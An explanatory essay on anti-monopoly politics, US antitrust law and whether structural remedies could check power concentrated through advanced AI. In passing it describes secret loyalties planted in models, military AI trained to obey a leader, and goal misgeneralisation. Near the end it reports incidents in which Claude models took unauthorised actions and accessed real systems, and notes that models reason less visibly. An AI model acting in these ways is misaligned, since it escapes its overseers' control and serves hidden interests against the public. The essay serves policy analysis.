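# Anti-monopoly politics and the control of advanced AI

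## What anti-monopoly politics is and what power AI could concentrate

Anti-monopoly politics is organised political effort to limit concentrated private economic power. The tradition is mainly American and took shape in the late nineteenth century, when a few very large business combinations, known as trusts, came to dominate industries such as oil, sugar, tobacco and steel. Its best-known tool is antitrust law, called competition law in other countries, which targets cartels, monopolisation and anticompetitive mergers. Regulation and public ownership are also among its tools.

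Some people in that tradition now want to use it against the companies that build advanced AI. Other writers, from AI risk research, fear that AI could let a handful of people gain largely unchecked power over everyone else. Both groups talk about concentrated power but often mean different things by it. Whether anti-monopoly politics could check the power that AI makes possible, or would only hand it to somebody else, depends first on what that politics and that power are.

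### Brandeis's argument about size

Louis Brandeis was a Boston lawyer who advised Woodrow Wilson in the 1912 presidential campaign and joined the Supreme Court in 1916. He gave the anti-monopoly tradition its central claim that a private firm can grow too powerful for a democracy to tolerate, even if its managers behave well. He explained his reasoning in testimony to a federal commission on industrial relations in January 1915 (in Strum's *Brandeis on Democracy*, 1995).

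Brandeis told the commission that American workers had a vote in politics but none at work. A very large corporation could outlast any strike, so unions could not correct the imbalance. He said this had created "within the State a state so powerful" that ordinary social forces could not cope with it. He thought most managers resisted unions in good faith, but that nobody with absolute power could be trusted to give up part of it. He also thought bankers who sat on many boards could not know enough about any one business to govern it properly. He compared the large corporation to an oversized truck, since a community limits the size of trucks on its roads however skilled and considerate the drivers are. He wanted workers to share in running their industries, and he thought the law might have to limit a firm's size if it was too strong for any union to bring that about.

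Brandeis returned to the subject of size as a Supreme Court justice, in a case about a Florida licence fee on shops that rose with the number of shops a company owned. Thirteen chains sued, and the Court struck the law down by six votes to three. Brandeis (1933), in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis*, pointed to 200 corporations that controlled about a quarter of the national wealth, and to the few hundred people who really ran them. He wrote that such firms were "sometimes able to dominate the state". His argument did not depend on the chains being monopolies, because he held that excessive size could harm a community just as monopoly could. He also explained how earlier limits on size had failed. New York capped the capital of most business corporations until 1890, but companies could incorporate in New Jersey and still do business in New York, and the seven largest trusts of 1904 all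 had New Jersey charters. The large industrial states gave up their limits to avoid losing the revenue.

### What the main statutes forbid

Congress put only part of this worry into law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids separate firms from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing between rivals, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", a case-by-case inquiry into the firms' market power and the agreement's effect on competition.

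Section 2 of the same act forbids monopolising, even by a firm acting alone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025), a primer for members of Congress, having a monopoly is not itself an offence. A plaintiff must prove both that the firm has monopoly power and that it has shut out rivals by some means other than a better product or sharper business sense. Courts usually infer monopoly power from a market share of at least 60 per cent together with high barriers to entry.

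Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The federal agencies decide which mergers look suspect by squaring each firm's market share and adding up the results. Four firms with shares of 30, 30, 30 and 10 per cent give a total of 2,800. If two of the firms with 30 per cent merged, the total would rise to 4,600. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume harm if a merger takes the total above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100, though the companies can rebut the presumption.

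The Federal Trade Commission Act, also passed in 1914, created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and banned "unfair methods of competition". The Supreme Court reads those words to cover every violation of the Sherman Act and some conduct that violates only its spirit. Only the FTC can sue under this ban. The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act and can bring criminal charges for clear violations such as price-fixing. According to the FTC's guide, the maximum penalties are ten years in prison for an individual and, ordinarily, $100 million for a company. State attorneys general can also bring antitrust cases, and private parties who were harmed can sue for three times their losses.

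None of these provisions lets a court break up a firm merely because it is large, or because its owner has the president's ear.

### The consumer welfare standard and the revolt against it

Into the 1970s, the agencies relied on bright-line rules against concentration, and some judges gave openly political reasons for them. Justice William Douglas, writing for four dissenting justices in 1948, said that industrial power should be "scattered into many hands" so that people's fortunes would not depend on the whims of a few self-appointed men. Khan (2018), in *The Ideological Roots of America's Market Power Problem*, sets that passage beside Justice Antonin Scalia's 2004 opinion for the Court, which called charging monopoly prices "an important element of the free-market system" because the prospect of doing so encourages firms to take risks.

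The Chicago School, a group of scholars who held that markets mostly correct themselves, came between the two. Robert Bork and Ward Bowman argued in 1965 that competition matters only as a means to efficiency, and that growing concentration is a sign that larger firms do the job more cheaply. Judge Frank Easterbrook later argued that courts do more lasting harm by condemning a useful practice than by allowing a harmful one, because high prices attract new firms and the harm fades, while a mistaken precedent stays. From the late 1970s US courts adopted the consumer welfare standard, under which they judge conduct in antitrust cases by its effect on prices, output and quality. The standard's exact meaning is still disputed, but the Congressional Research Service finds that social and political aims now have little influence on the outcome of cases.

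Khan replies to Easterbrook that dominant firms often keep new entrants out, so the expected correction never arrives. She also says that Congress meant the statutes to disperse power, but the history is less one-sided than she makes it sound. The FTC, which she later chaired, says the laws have aimed for over a century to protect competition for the benefit of consumers. Defenders of the standard also have a practical point, because a court can hear evidence about prices, but it is much less clear what evidence would prove that a company has too much political power. Bork and Bowman objected to "social policy" in antitrust partly because it made the law unpredictable. Khan answers that the law is hardly predictable under the rule of reason, where hired economists contradict each other at great expense and plaintiffs almost always lose. She would rather have plain rules about structure.

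Prospect's *Could this idea save the Democrats?* (2026) traces the anti-monopoly movement back to Barry Lynn, a journalist who covered globalisation. In 1999 an earthquake in Taiwan closed factories in California, Texas, Japan and Germany within days, and Lynn began to ask how so many of them had come to depend on a single Taiwanese semiconductor. He published a book on monopoly in 2010, and Lina Khan worked with him at the think tank New America. In 2017 Khan published an essay arguing that Amazon's low prices were a way to gain dominance rather than a sign of healthy competition. Jonathan Kanter, an established lawyer unhappy with the rise of the large technology companies, was another early member, and Tim Wu, a legal scholar, argued for breaking up Facebook.

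They became known as neo-Brandeisians. In *The New Brandeis Movement*, Khan traces their ideas through Brandeis to James Madison's hopes for a democratic distribution of power. Other reformers also want tougher antitrust enforcement, but according to an article in the American Bar Association's *Antitrust Law Journal*, neo-Brandeisians differ because they oppose concentration itself, even where a large firm is efficient and does not abuse its position, and want to prevent oligarchy in politics as well as exploitation in markets.

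In 2021 President Biden made Khan chair of the FTC, put Kanter in charge of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and brought Wu into the White House. Crane (2025), in *Neo-Brandeis Goes to Washington*, concludes that the revolution they promised did not happen, since they brought no more cases than earlier administrations and most of their novel theories failed. He adds that a verdict now would be premature, because the Chicago School spent decades persuading students, lawyers and judges before it won anything. Lambert (2025), in *'New Right' Antitrust*, complains that Donald Trump's officials have kept the essential features of their approach and turned them to conservative ends. Khan has since turned to AI. In an interview with Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers (2026), *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*, she argued that the government should use the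 laws it has against the AI giants. Days later she dismissed the industry's promises to police itself as "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

### How AI could concentrate power

The fear about AI goes well beyond high prices. Rose Hadshar describes it in *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She focuses on what people might do with AI systems that obey them, which is a separate problem from AI systems seizing power for themselves.

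She starts from the fact that power today is very unequal but still spread out. No country produces more than about a quarter of world output, and Walmart, the largest company by revenue, has revenue equal to about 0.6 per cent of that output. Big undertakings also need many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Whoever runs such an enterprise has to keep those people at least partly convinced that it is worth doing.

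Automation could remove that constraint. If AI systems do most work more cheaply than people, income shifts from workers to the owners of capital, and workers lose the leverage of being needed. Small groups with access to the best systems could carry out projects that once took huge staffs, and companies already run some models that they do not release. Hadshar's remaining mechanism is the most speculative. The first company to automate AI research might set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems, and might pull so far ahead that other frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the best capability of the day) could not catch up.

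Brandeis would have recognised the worry about a state within the State. His favoured remedy was for organised workers to force concessions from the corporation, with the law stepping in where they were too weak. But workers whose labour nobody needs cannot force concessions by withholding it, so only the law would remain to restrain the corporation.

Hadshar sees three routes from economic strength to political control. One is a power grab, in which a person or group seizes an existing institution. A head of state might have military AI trained to obey him rather than the law. Company insiders might build a secret loyalty into their AI models, a hidden tendency to serve the insiders that passes from one generation of models to the next. A group far ahead in hacking might take over a country's military systems.

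Economic forces could also concentrate power without anyone seizing it. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing a few AI companies has less reason to look after citizens who no longer pay much tax. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, now pays for human labour, and a company whose AI replaced that labour could collect a good part of the money. In the extreme case, one company or country might become richer than the rest of the world combined. The last route is interference with what people can know: secrecy, change too fast to follow, AI advisers biased towards the companies that made them, and lobbying tailored to each legislator. Hadshar doubts that this would be enough alone, but it would make the other routes harder to see and resist.

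Her invented scenario applies this to a merger. A company called Apex AI wins three of the nine seats on a government council that runs American AI development, and it supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. Apex then plans to merge with a rival, which would give one firm 60 per cent of the computing power behind US AI. When the president proposes to block the merger, the council's economic models forecast that doing so would lead to collapse and a Chinese lead. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, mostly products of the same two firms, and are told that the merger is good for the nation. The president's proposal fails. The story is fictional, but it illustrates a real difficulty for antitrust. Section 7 of the Clayton Act plainly covers such a merger, but the officials who would have to invoke it rely on advice from the company they would be acting against.

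AI may well not concentrate power in these ways. Hadshar allows that the loop of self-improvement could be weak, that commercial competition could keep good models in many hands, and that voters, courts and the press could successfully defend their own power. It matters which of her mechanisms turns out to be strong, because not all of them require a monopoly. A company with a runaway lead would be a familiar kind of monopolist, though an unusually dangerous one. But ten evenly matched AI companies could together replace most workers, which would shift power from labour to capital without creating a monopoly for a court to break up.

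### Four kinds of power

Four things tend to run together when people call a company powerful.

Market power is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing customers. Khan's example is Luxottica, which by her figures controlled 60 per cent of the US sunglasses market. That share may let a firm overcharge for sunglasses, but it does not give the firm control over the military.

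Wealth is command over money and what money buys. Walmart has more revenue than any other company, yet in a town with several other supermarkets it cannot raise its prices and expect shoppers to stay. (A neo-Brandeisian would add that it may still squeeze its suppliers, which is market power on the buying side.)

Political influence is the ability to change what officials and lawmakers decide. The New York Life Insurance Company gave $48,702.50 to Theodore Roosevelt's 1904 campaign. Strum recounts that insurers in this period also kept a secret fund to pay off state legislators. New York Life was one of several large insurers and did not need a monopoly to make its contribution.

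Coercive power is the ability to make people comply by force or the threat of it. In 1967 sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, without needing a fortune or any market share. Hadshar explains that such small forces can succeed when other troops stand aside because they are afraid, confused, or think the outcome is already settled.

One kind of power can turn into another, and Khan argues that dominant firms routinely use economic power to win favourable policies. But this takes time and can fail, and a firm can start with the most dangerous kind, coercive power. For example, a small contractor might write the control software for a country's military drones, bid against rivals for every contract, earn a modest profit and give nothing to politicians. If its engineers have secretly designed the software to obey the firm, it has coercive power and none of the other three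 kinds, and an antitrust agency looking at its market share would see nothing wrong.

### Telling a check from a redirection

A measure that hurts an AI company does not necessarily reduce the power that matters. Its effect depends on who can take the decisive actions afterwards. The measure may leave that power untouched. It checks the power if it disperses it among several holders who cannot easily act together, or if it makes the existing holder answerable by requiring the consent of others who are free to refuse. It redirects the power if control passes to a new holder and stays about as concentrated as before, even if the public prefers the new holder. Hadshar herself warns that closer government oversight of AI companies might make a power grab by a company harder and one by officials easier.

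Suppose a company called Meridian runs the only AI system good enough to manage a country's electricity grid, ports and police dispatch, and three executives hold the credentials needed to change its instructions.

A court might split Meridian into four firms, each serving a different part of the country with a full copy of the system and its own engineers and data centres. This would disperse control, whereas selling off Meridian's billing business would only make the company smaller.

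Parliament might instead leave Meridian whole and require a judge and an independent engineer to approve every change of instructions. That would make control accountable, as long as neither the company nor the government could dismiss the judge or the engineer.

The state might instead take over Meridian and give the credentials to the interior minister and two aides. Ministers answer to voters, which provides some check on them, but a much weaker one once the minister alone directs the police and can shut off the electricity. Unless someone else can refuse the minister's instructions, the takeover only transfers control to the minister.

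Finally, an antitrust agency might prove that Meridian overcharges, and a court might order it to cut its fees by a third. Customers would gain and Meridian's market power would shrink. The case would be a complete success under the consumer welfare standard, but the same three executives would still hold the credentials.

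## The case that anti-monopoly politics can check AI power

Splitting the imaginary Meridian into four independent companies would disperse control over its system. Supporters of an anti-monopoly approach to AI think the law can do something similar to the real industry, before any company holds a position like Meridian's. Two American law professors, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, work the idea out in most detail. Lina Khan shares much of their view, as do the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Put together, their argument runs like this:

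1. A few firms control the layers of the AI supply chain on which everybody else depends.
2. Economic control of that kind turns into political control.
3. The law can reach those layers, with tools that governments have already used on railways and telephones.
4. Acting early is cheaper than acting late.
5. So rules about the industry's structure, adopted now, would keep power over AI dispersed.

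### Who controls the layers

In 2024, the ChatGPT application passed users' questions to a model, GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's data centres on chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Narechania and Sitaraman use this example to distinguish four layers of the supply chain: hardware, cloud computing (renting out computing power over the internet), models and applications. Many companies make applications, but few supply the lower layers. By their 2023 figures, Nvidia had 80 to 95 per cent of the market for the graphics chips used in AI. Only Samsung could make chips as small and powerful as TSMC's, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, built the machines needed to print the smallest ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing.

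These firms have also used investments to gain influence in the layers above. Von Thun (2023), in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*, describes Amazon's agreement to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic promised to build its models on Amazon's cloud and chips, and Amazon's engineers got privileged access to the models. Microsoft had a similar arrangement with OpenAI, worth $10 billion. Von Thun, who works for Open Markets, thinks the cloud companies wanted to keep some influence over whoever succeeded if their own models failed.

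Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models, which anyone can download and run, would solve the problem of concentration, because whoever downloads a model still has to rent computers to run it, usually from the same three companies. They also point out that Amazon built a database service on the open-source program MongoDB and sold it in competition with the program's own makers. This shows that free models would leave the lower layers as concentrated as before, but not that open models cannot compete with closed ones.

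Narechania has argued elsewhere that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. The first premise does not depend on that claim, since it requires only that the lower layers are concentrated now and will not become competitive on their own.

### How economic control becomes political

Lobbying is the most familiar way for large companies to influence policy. They lobby on tax and labour law as well as on the rules for their own industry. Narechania and Sitaraman cite political scientists who found that policy follows the preferences of the wealthy when they conflict with those of the majority, though other scholars dispute how often that happens. A few companies whose models answer most people's questions could also influence what the public talks about. Von Thun adds that officials depend on the companies for expertise,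 and he considers the voluntary safety commitments that governments have negotiated with them a clear case of corporate capture.

States' dependence on cloud providers may matter more than lobbying. Government departments and armed forces already rely on commercial cloud services, and switching providers is slow and expensive. A state is in a weak position to threaten its provider with a fine if it cannot switch to another.

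The AI Now Institute goes further in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, writing that "it's not just market power we need to be concerned with", because a group of technology oligarchs is using AI to justify remaking the economy and the state. Its main example is DOGE, the cost-cutting operation that Elon Musk led inside the US government in 2025, whose staff gained access to large stores of citizens' data. The example is serious, but it is better evidence of what a very rich man can do with a president's favour than of the effects of concentration in the AI supply chain. Musk owed his position to the president, and his AI company, xAI, did not dominate any market.

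So the second premise is well supported if it means that dominant firms gain influence over policy. The further claim that this influence becomes control is harder to support, and these writers mostly assume it.

### What each tool would do

The lower layers of the AI industry are easier for a government to regulate than applications because they contain perhaps a dozen companies rather than thousands, and those companies' data centres and factories are hard to hide. Most of the proposed tools come from law developed for railways, telephone networks and electricity supply.

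**Structural separation** bars a company from being in two lines of business at once. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped American railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that a railway that owned a coal mine could not shut out competing mines. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the layers above it, and von Thun also suggests separating the ownership of clouds and models. Google, for example, would have to choose between its cloud business and its Gemini models. A cloud company with no model of its own has no reason to deny other developers computing power, and nobody would own both the computers and the model that everyone uses.

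The rule is fairly easy to enforce, since a regulator only has to check who owns what. Narechania and Sitaraman would not yet separate chips from cloud services, because designing the two together may bring engineering benefits. They do not discuss frontier developers that build data centres purely for their own use. Such a developer would not be selling cloud services, so it might escape the rule.

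**Non-discrimination duties** require a company to serve every customer on the same published terms. Separation alone does not ensure this, because an independent cloud company could still favour some customers or set prices that only they could pay. The same duty could apply to chips while they are scarce. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a report that Nvidia preferred not to give large allocations to firms trying to compete with it. Under a duty of equal treatment, a supplier could no longer choose who gets to build advanced AI. But this duty is harder to enforce than separation, since regulators have to detect unequal treatment, and the customers best placed to report it may be afraid of their supplier.

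**Interoperability rules** reduce suppliers' power to dictate terms by making it easier for customers to leave. Telephone companies kept customers partly because switching meant losing their phone number, until regulators required companies to transfer it. An equivalent for AI would be a common interface that let a business switch its software from an OpenAI model to one from Google or a newcomer without rebuilding it. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest requiring competitors to train a shared model through federated learning, which lets each company keep its data on its own systems.

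**Merger control** lets authorities stop a leading firm from buying a company that might replace it. Von Thun, Radsch and Nie, in *AI and Market Concentration*, want authorities to use their existing powers, including Section 7 of the Clayton Act, against partnerships as well as acquisitions. Most large AI deals have been partnerships. Keeping the firms separate matters beyond its effect on prices, because different people then control each firm's decisions.

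Von Thun and colleagues also propose **public-utility rules** for cloud computing, which would treat computing power rather like electricity and give everyone fair and transparent access. Utility regulators have sometimes also set prices that leave the owner a reasonable return. Under such rules, the owner would keep the machines but lose much of its freedom to decide who uses them and at what price.

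A **public option** is a government service that competes with private ones. A public cloud would give researchers and small developers an alternative to private clouds and make it harder for those clouds to raise prices. Japan was building a supercomputer for this purpose when Narechania and Sitaraman wrote. They were less sure about the American plan for a National AI Research Resource, which could spend public money on computing time from the same few cloud companies. They expect a public cloud to increase competition only marginally, and they also suggest cooperatives, which are firms owned and controlled by their users.

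### Why rules in advance, and why now

Antitrust lawsuits could in principle reach much of this conduct, but Narechania and Sitaraman think they would usually fail. If a cloud company sells below cost until a new rival goes out of business, the Supreme Court requires the plaintiff to show that the company was likely to recoup its losses afterwards, and the Court has said that such schemes are rare. A plaintiff might also challenge a company that charges outside developers a high price for computing while its own developers pay little. But in a 2009 case about AT&T's broadband lines, the Court held that a firm with no duty to sell to its rivals wholesale also had no duty to set prices that let them compete. An older doctrine would make a monopolist share a facility that its competitors need and cannot build, but in 2004 the Court declined to adopt or reject it and warned that forced sharing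 might discourage investment.

Even a strong antitrust case starts after the harm, takes years and binds only the company that loses. By the time it ends, customers may be locked in. Private firms may also hesitate to sue a supplier they depend on. Narechania and Sitaraman would still bring cases, because a big one can deter other companies, and AI Now is encouraged by the rulings that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising. But they want rules that shape the market before the harm occurs.

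Narechania and Sitaraman's argument for acting quickly draws on the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, officials know too little to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, its makers have become too powerful to regulate. On the first problem, Narechania and Sitaraman say nobody needs to predict what the next model will do, because the ownership of chips and cloud computing changes much more slowly than the technology.

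That seems right for chips and clouds. AI Now made a similar claim about models in 2025, saying that the main players had hardly changed in two years. But its list includes xAI, which Musk founded only in 2023, so a newcomer with enough money could still get in. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that a badly drawn rule made in advance could also keep newcomers out. If they are right that companies gain political strength as they grow, it was probably easiest to act in 2024, when they wrote.

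### The precedents: IBM and AT&T

Khan's argument for early action relies on history. *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way* (Bove, 2023) summarises an essay Khan published in the *New York Times* while she chaired the FTC. In 1969 the government sued to break up IBM, which had about 70 per cent of the computer market. Under that pressure IBM began to sell its software separately from its machines, which gave independent software companies an opening. Khan credits the change with "trillions of dollars of growth". She also cites the government's 1974 case against AT&T, which ended in a 1982 settlement that made the company give up its local telephone businesses.

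The IBM example is suggestive at best. The government dropped the case after thirteen years, so the benefit came from the threat of a breakup. Nobody can say how the software industry would have grown without the lawsuit. An earlier AT&T case is much better evidence.

AT&T and its subsidiaries ran nearly all of America's long-distance telephone network in the 1950s. They bought their equipment from AT&T's own manufacturer, Western Electric, which had more than 90 per cent of the telephone equipment market. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing firms. The Defense Department, which relied on AT&T's research laboratories, lobbied hard for the company. The attorney general asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and the company's list became the starting point for a settlement.

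The settlement, a consent decree of January 1956, left the Bell System intact. Its two main terms required Bell to license its existing patents free to nearly anyone who asked and to stay out of every business except telecommunications. The first term opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all US patents then in force. Bell's laboratories had invented the transistor and the solar cell, and 58 per cent of the patents had their main use outside telecommunications.

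In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured how other inventors used Bell's free patents. Patents have to cite the earlier patents they build on, even free ones, so the economists counted other companies' citations to Bell's patents. They compared 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit began with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, field of technology and number of citations up to 1949.

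From 1949 to 1954 the two groups attracted citations at the same rate. Bell's patents began to attract more in 1955, by which time companies could have known that free licensing was coming, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Between those years, each Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17 per cent more than the estimated 0.115 without the decree. Citations from young, small firms and individual inventors rose by 32 per cent, and those from everyone else by 6 per cent. Watzinger and colleagues also looked at four large companies that already had access to Bell's patents and found that their citations of those patents did not rise, so a general surge of interest in Bell's kind of technology is an unlikely explanation.

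Almost none of the increase came in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Anyone could now make a telephone using Bell's inventions, but Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A witness told Congress that a right to manufacture was useless "if there is no market in which you can sell the product". Outside telecommunications, newcomers could sell to customers Bell did not control. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also found a lasting rise in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

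Unlike the first AT&T case, the second changed the industry's structure, and the results were different. According to a ProMarket article, patenting in the sector affected by the breakup grew 19 per cent more than in comparable sectors, or about 1,000 extra patents a year, and inventors tried a wider range of technical approaches.

This history supports the movement's preference for separation over milder rules. If a government forced the leading developers to share their models but left the same firms in control of the clouds and the most widely used software, it might repeat the 1956 result, in which new products flourished except where the dominant firms controlled the customers. The ban on Bell entering other industries may also have helped, because a start-up that built on Bell's transistor patents knew that Bell could not follow it into the market.

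But patent counts measure innovation, and the 1956 case is less encouraging about power, which is the subject of the movement's claim. The Bell System was so useful to the military that one part of the government protected it from another, and the company helped write its own remedy. A frontier developer whose models the armed forces depend on could expect similar help.

### Prices, access and political power

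Most of these tools govern what a company may charge and whom it must serve. If Congress adopted all of them, a frontier developer would rent its computers from an independent utility at a published price, and its customers could leave whenever they liked. But its engineers could still hide a secret loyalty in a model, and a president could still order a military version that obeyed only him. The movement did not design its programme with a coup in mind. Narechania and Sitaraman devote about two pages of their 75-page article to democracy, and those pages deal with public debate, lobbying and wealth. Von Thun lists "planetary extinction" among the improbable risks that companies use to distract regulators.

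Its members would reply that the objection separates economic and political power too sharply. Von Thun argues that safeguards on the use of AI will fail as long as the companies are strong enough to evade or rewrite them. That would apply to a law against secret loyalties as much as to a privacy law. Reducing the companies' economic power would not replace such a law, but it might allow a legislature to pass one and an agency to enforce it. Narechania and Sitaraman also worry about armed forces that rely on a single model. With several independent suppliers, a government could compare their systems and drop any it no longer trusted.

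The AI Now Institute would add that anti-monopoly politics has always been about more than price and access. Its plan for a campaign against the AI industry calls this "a fight about power, not progress" and gives much of its attention to organising workers and opposing data centres. Local protests have already led to pauses in data-centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile. A community with the power to refuse a data centre can block it whatever the company's market share.

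The reply is convincing when power builds up slowly, through money and dependence, because competitors and legislators have time to respond. It is much less convincing when insiders act suddenly. A rival's equally good model would help only if someone outside the plot could use it in time.

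## The case that it would miss the power or move it elsewhere

Some critics of the anti-monopoly approach think antitrust law cannot reach the power that AI creates. Others think it can, but that the power would then pass to somebody else. People often make both complaints at once. The two could be true of different measures but not of the same one, because a court order that leaves a company's power alone does not move it. In the Meridian example, a lawsuit over fees left the executives in control of the grid, while a state takeover moved that control to a minister.

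### Crane's four pillars

Daniel Crane, the law professor who concluded that the neo-Brandeisians had not achieved their revolution, also predicts that AI, together with robotics, synthetic biology and other new technologies, will make most antitrust law obsolete within years or decades (Crane 2024, *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*). He stresses that he does not want the monopolies he foresees. He argues that antitrust law rests on four assumptions, which he calls pillars. The assumptions about information and incentives explain why a society should want competition, and those about structure and conduct explain how the law can secure it.

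The assumption about information comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argued in 1945 that no central planner could know what millions of people want, but that prices in a competitive market gather this knowledge without any one person having to know it all. Competition also shows which firms are good at their work, because the others go out of business. Crane expects AI to be better than markets at both learning what people want and identifying good firms. Amazon has patented a way of shipping goods before customers order them. Disney used cameras and a neural network to read the faces of test audiences in a 400-seat cinema. Companies also use AI to rate their workers and suppliers directly. He thinks companies will eventually shape people's wants as well as predict them.

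All of this could come true without weakening the anti-monopoly case much. Crane grants that antitrust has other justifications, such as protecting democracy and spreading power, and those are the ones neo-Brandeisians care about most. They would see a company's ability to shape what its customers want as a reason for stronger enforcement. A company that knows exactly what its customers want can also still overcharge them.

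Competition is supposed to give selfish firms a reason to serve their customers well. Judges cannot see a manager's motives, so in antitrust cases they mostly examine what firms do. Crane argues that AI reverses this, because nobody can follow how a large AI system reaches a decision, but its developers have to write down its objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise. In Crane's view, a regulator could read that statement, decide whether it serves the public, and no longer need competition to keep the firm honest. But recent research on AI suggests that an objective function reveals much less than Crane supposes.

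Antitrust law assumes that monopoly is avoidable and that breaking up large firms does society little harm. Crane doubts that either will remain true. An AI system with more users collects more data, which improves the system and attracts more users. Its skills may also carry over from one industry to another, so that a system built to write insurance might learn to prevent fires, then to build houses, then cars. The government could break up Standard Oil and AT&T with little harm because the advantages of size stopped increasing fairly early as they grew. Breaking up a giant AI-driven firm might mean giving up life-saving medicines and much cheaper goods, and Crane doubts that voters would accept that.

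If Crane is right, the movement is in serious trouble, because his argument counts against structural separation as well as lawsuits. But his argument is a forecast, and a similar one has failed before. Around 1900, many economists thought that high fixed costs made monopoly or price-fixing inevitable in much of manufacturing. Crane discusses this precedent and replies that AI's advantages of size will extend much further than those of earlier industries. He also admits that they may level off, which would leave room for several competitors. Only evidence about the AI industry's costs can show whether he is right.

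The remaining pillar is the belief that enforcers can detect and punish bad conduct. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only when there is an agreement between firms. Suppose two petrol stations each hand their pricing to an AI system told to maximise profit. Each system learns by trial and error that whenever it cuts its price the other station does the same, so both keep their prices high. Drivers pay what a cartel would charge, even though the stations have made no agreement. Crane cites research in which pricing algorithms consistently learned to raise prices without communicating.

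Rules against driving out rivals have a similar problem. Crane imagines an automated ice-cream machine beside a beach that learns to cut its price to just above cost whenever another seller appears, and the other sellers give up. Courts generally call low prices predatory only when they fall below cost, so they generally wouldn't count the machine's prices as predatory.

This is Crane's best argument, because it would hold even without giant firms. But it exposes a gap in the present rules that legislators can fill. The legal scholar Jonathan Baker has proposed that, in some industries where firms price by algorithm, courts should presume an agreement unless the firms can show that their prices follow costs and demand. Crane replies that such a rule would soon stop working as the systems became more autonomous and harder to interpret. Structural separation would not have that weakness, because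 it governs ownership rather than conduct. Crane also expects merger control to outlast the rest of antitrust law, because firms must notify the agencies before they combine. But merger control would not restrain a firm that could grow without limit, since it would not need to buy other firms.

### Whether a regulator could read an AI's aims

Crane's own answer to the decline of antitrust is regulation, which anti-monopoly politics has used since the railways. He wants regulators to control the AI's objective function rather than prices, because a firm that makes thousands of products with one AI system has no clear cost for any of them. The AI might have to maximise total benefit instead of profit, and divide that benefit among shareholders, customers and workers by a fixed formula. It could then weigh the cost of an illness, fund research into a treatment, and price the drug so that both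 patients and the firm gained. Regulators would approve the objective in advance and monitor the results, with the help of AI as capable as the firm's.

The plan assumes that a regulator can tell what a system is trying to do by reading its objective. Crane writes that an AI's intentions are "perfectly clear and discernible" to anyone with access to its objective function, and that it has no goals except those its programming gives it. One of his own examples suggests otherwise. Pricing algorithms that learn only from the prices they have charged tend towards monopoly prices, while those that also take account of what different prices would have earned tend towards competitive ones. Both kinds have profit as their objective, so a regulator who read only their objectives could not tell them apart.

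Modern AI models raise a deeper problem, because training adjusts a model until it produces the results developers reward, and developers do not write its aims into it. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the objective developers care about and the substitute they use in training, and warns that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps. Nobody knows how to express "drive safely and comfortably" fully in mathematical terms, and "the greatest total benefit" would be much harder to express.

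Even a perfect statement of a model's objective might not be enough. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 paper by Shah, Varma and colleagues, is subtitled "Why correct specifications aren't enough for correct goals". Suppose a company trains a model to buy parts at the lowest price, and one supplier is always the cheapest during training. The model may learn to prefer that supplier and keep buying from it after its prices rise. The written objective is correct, so a regulator reading it would see nothing wrong.

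Two firms could also file the same objective and produce models that behave differently if they use different training methods. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that behaviour carries over to new situations more reliably when a model learns it from further training on documents than from fine-tuning, the narrower training that usually comes later.

In several incidents in 2026, models behaved in ways nobody had specified. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and another in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. For the tests, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic blamed its own operational security, as well as the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do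 harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Looking inside the model instead would also be hard for a regulator. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that their team at Google DeepMind has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks and towards more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic. Lindsey worries that a model's written reasoning will reveal less and less, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. The Anthropic team now puts much of its effort into investigating bad behaviour after the fact, which often means working out what the model was "thinking", something courts also find hard to do with human managers.

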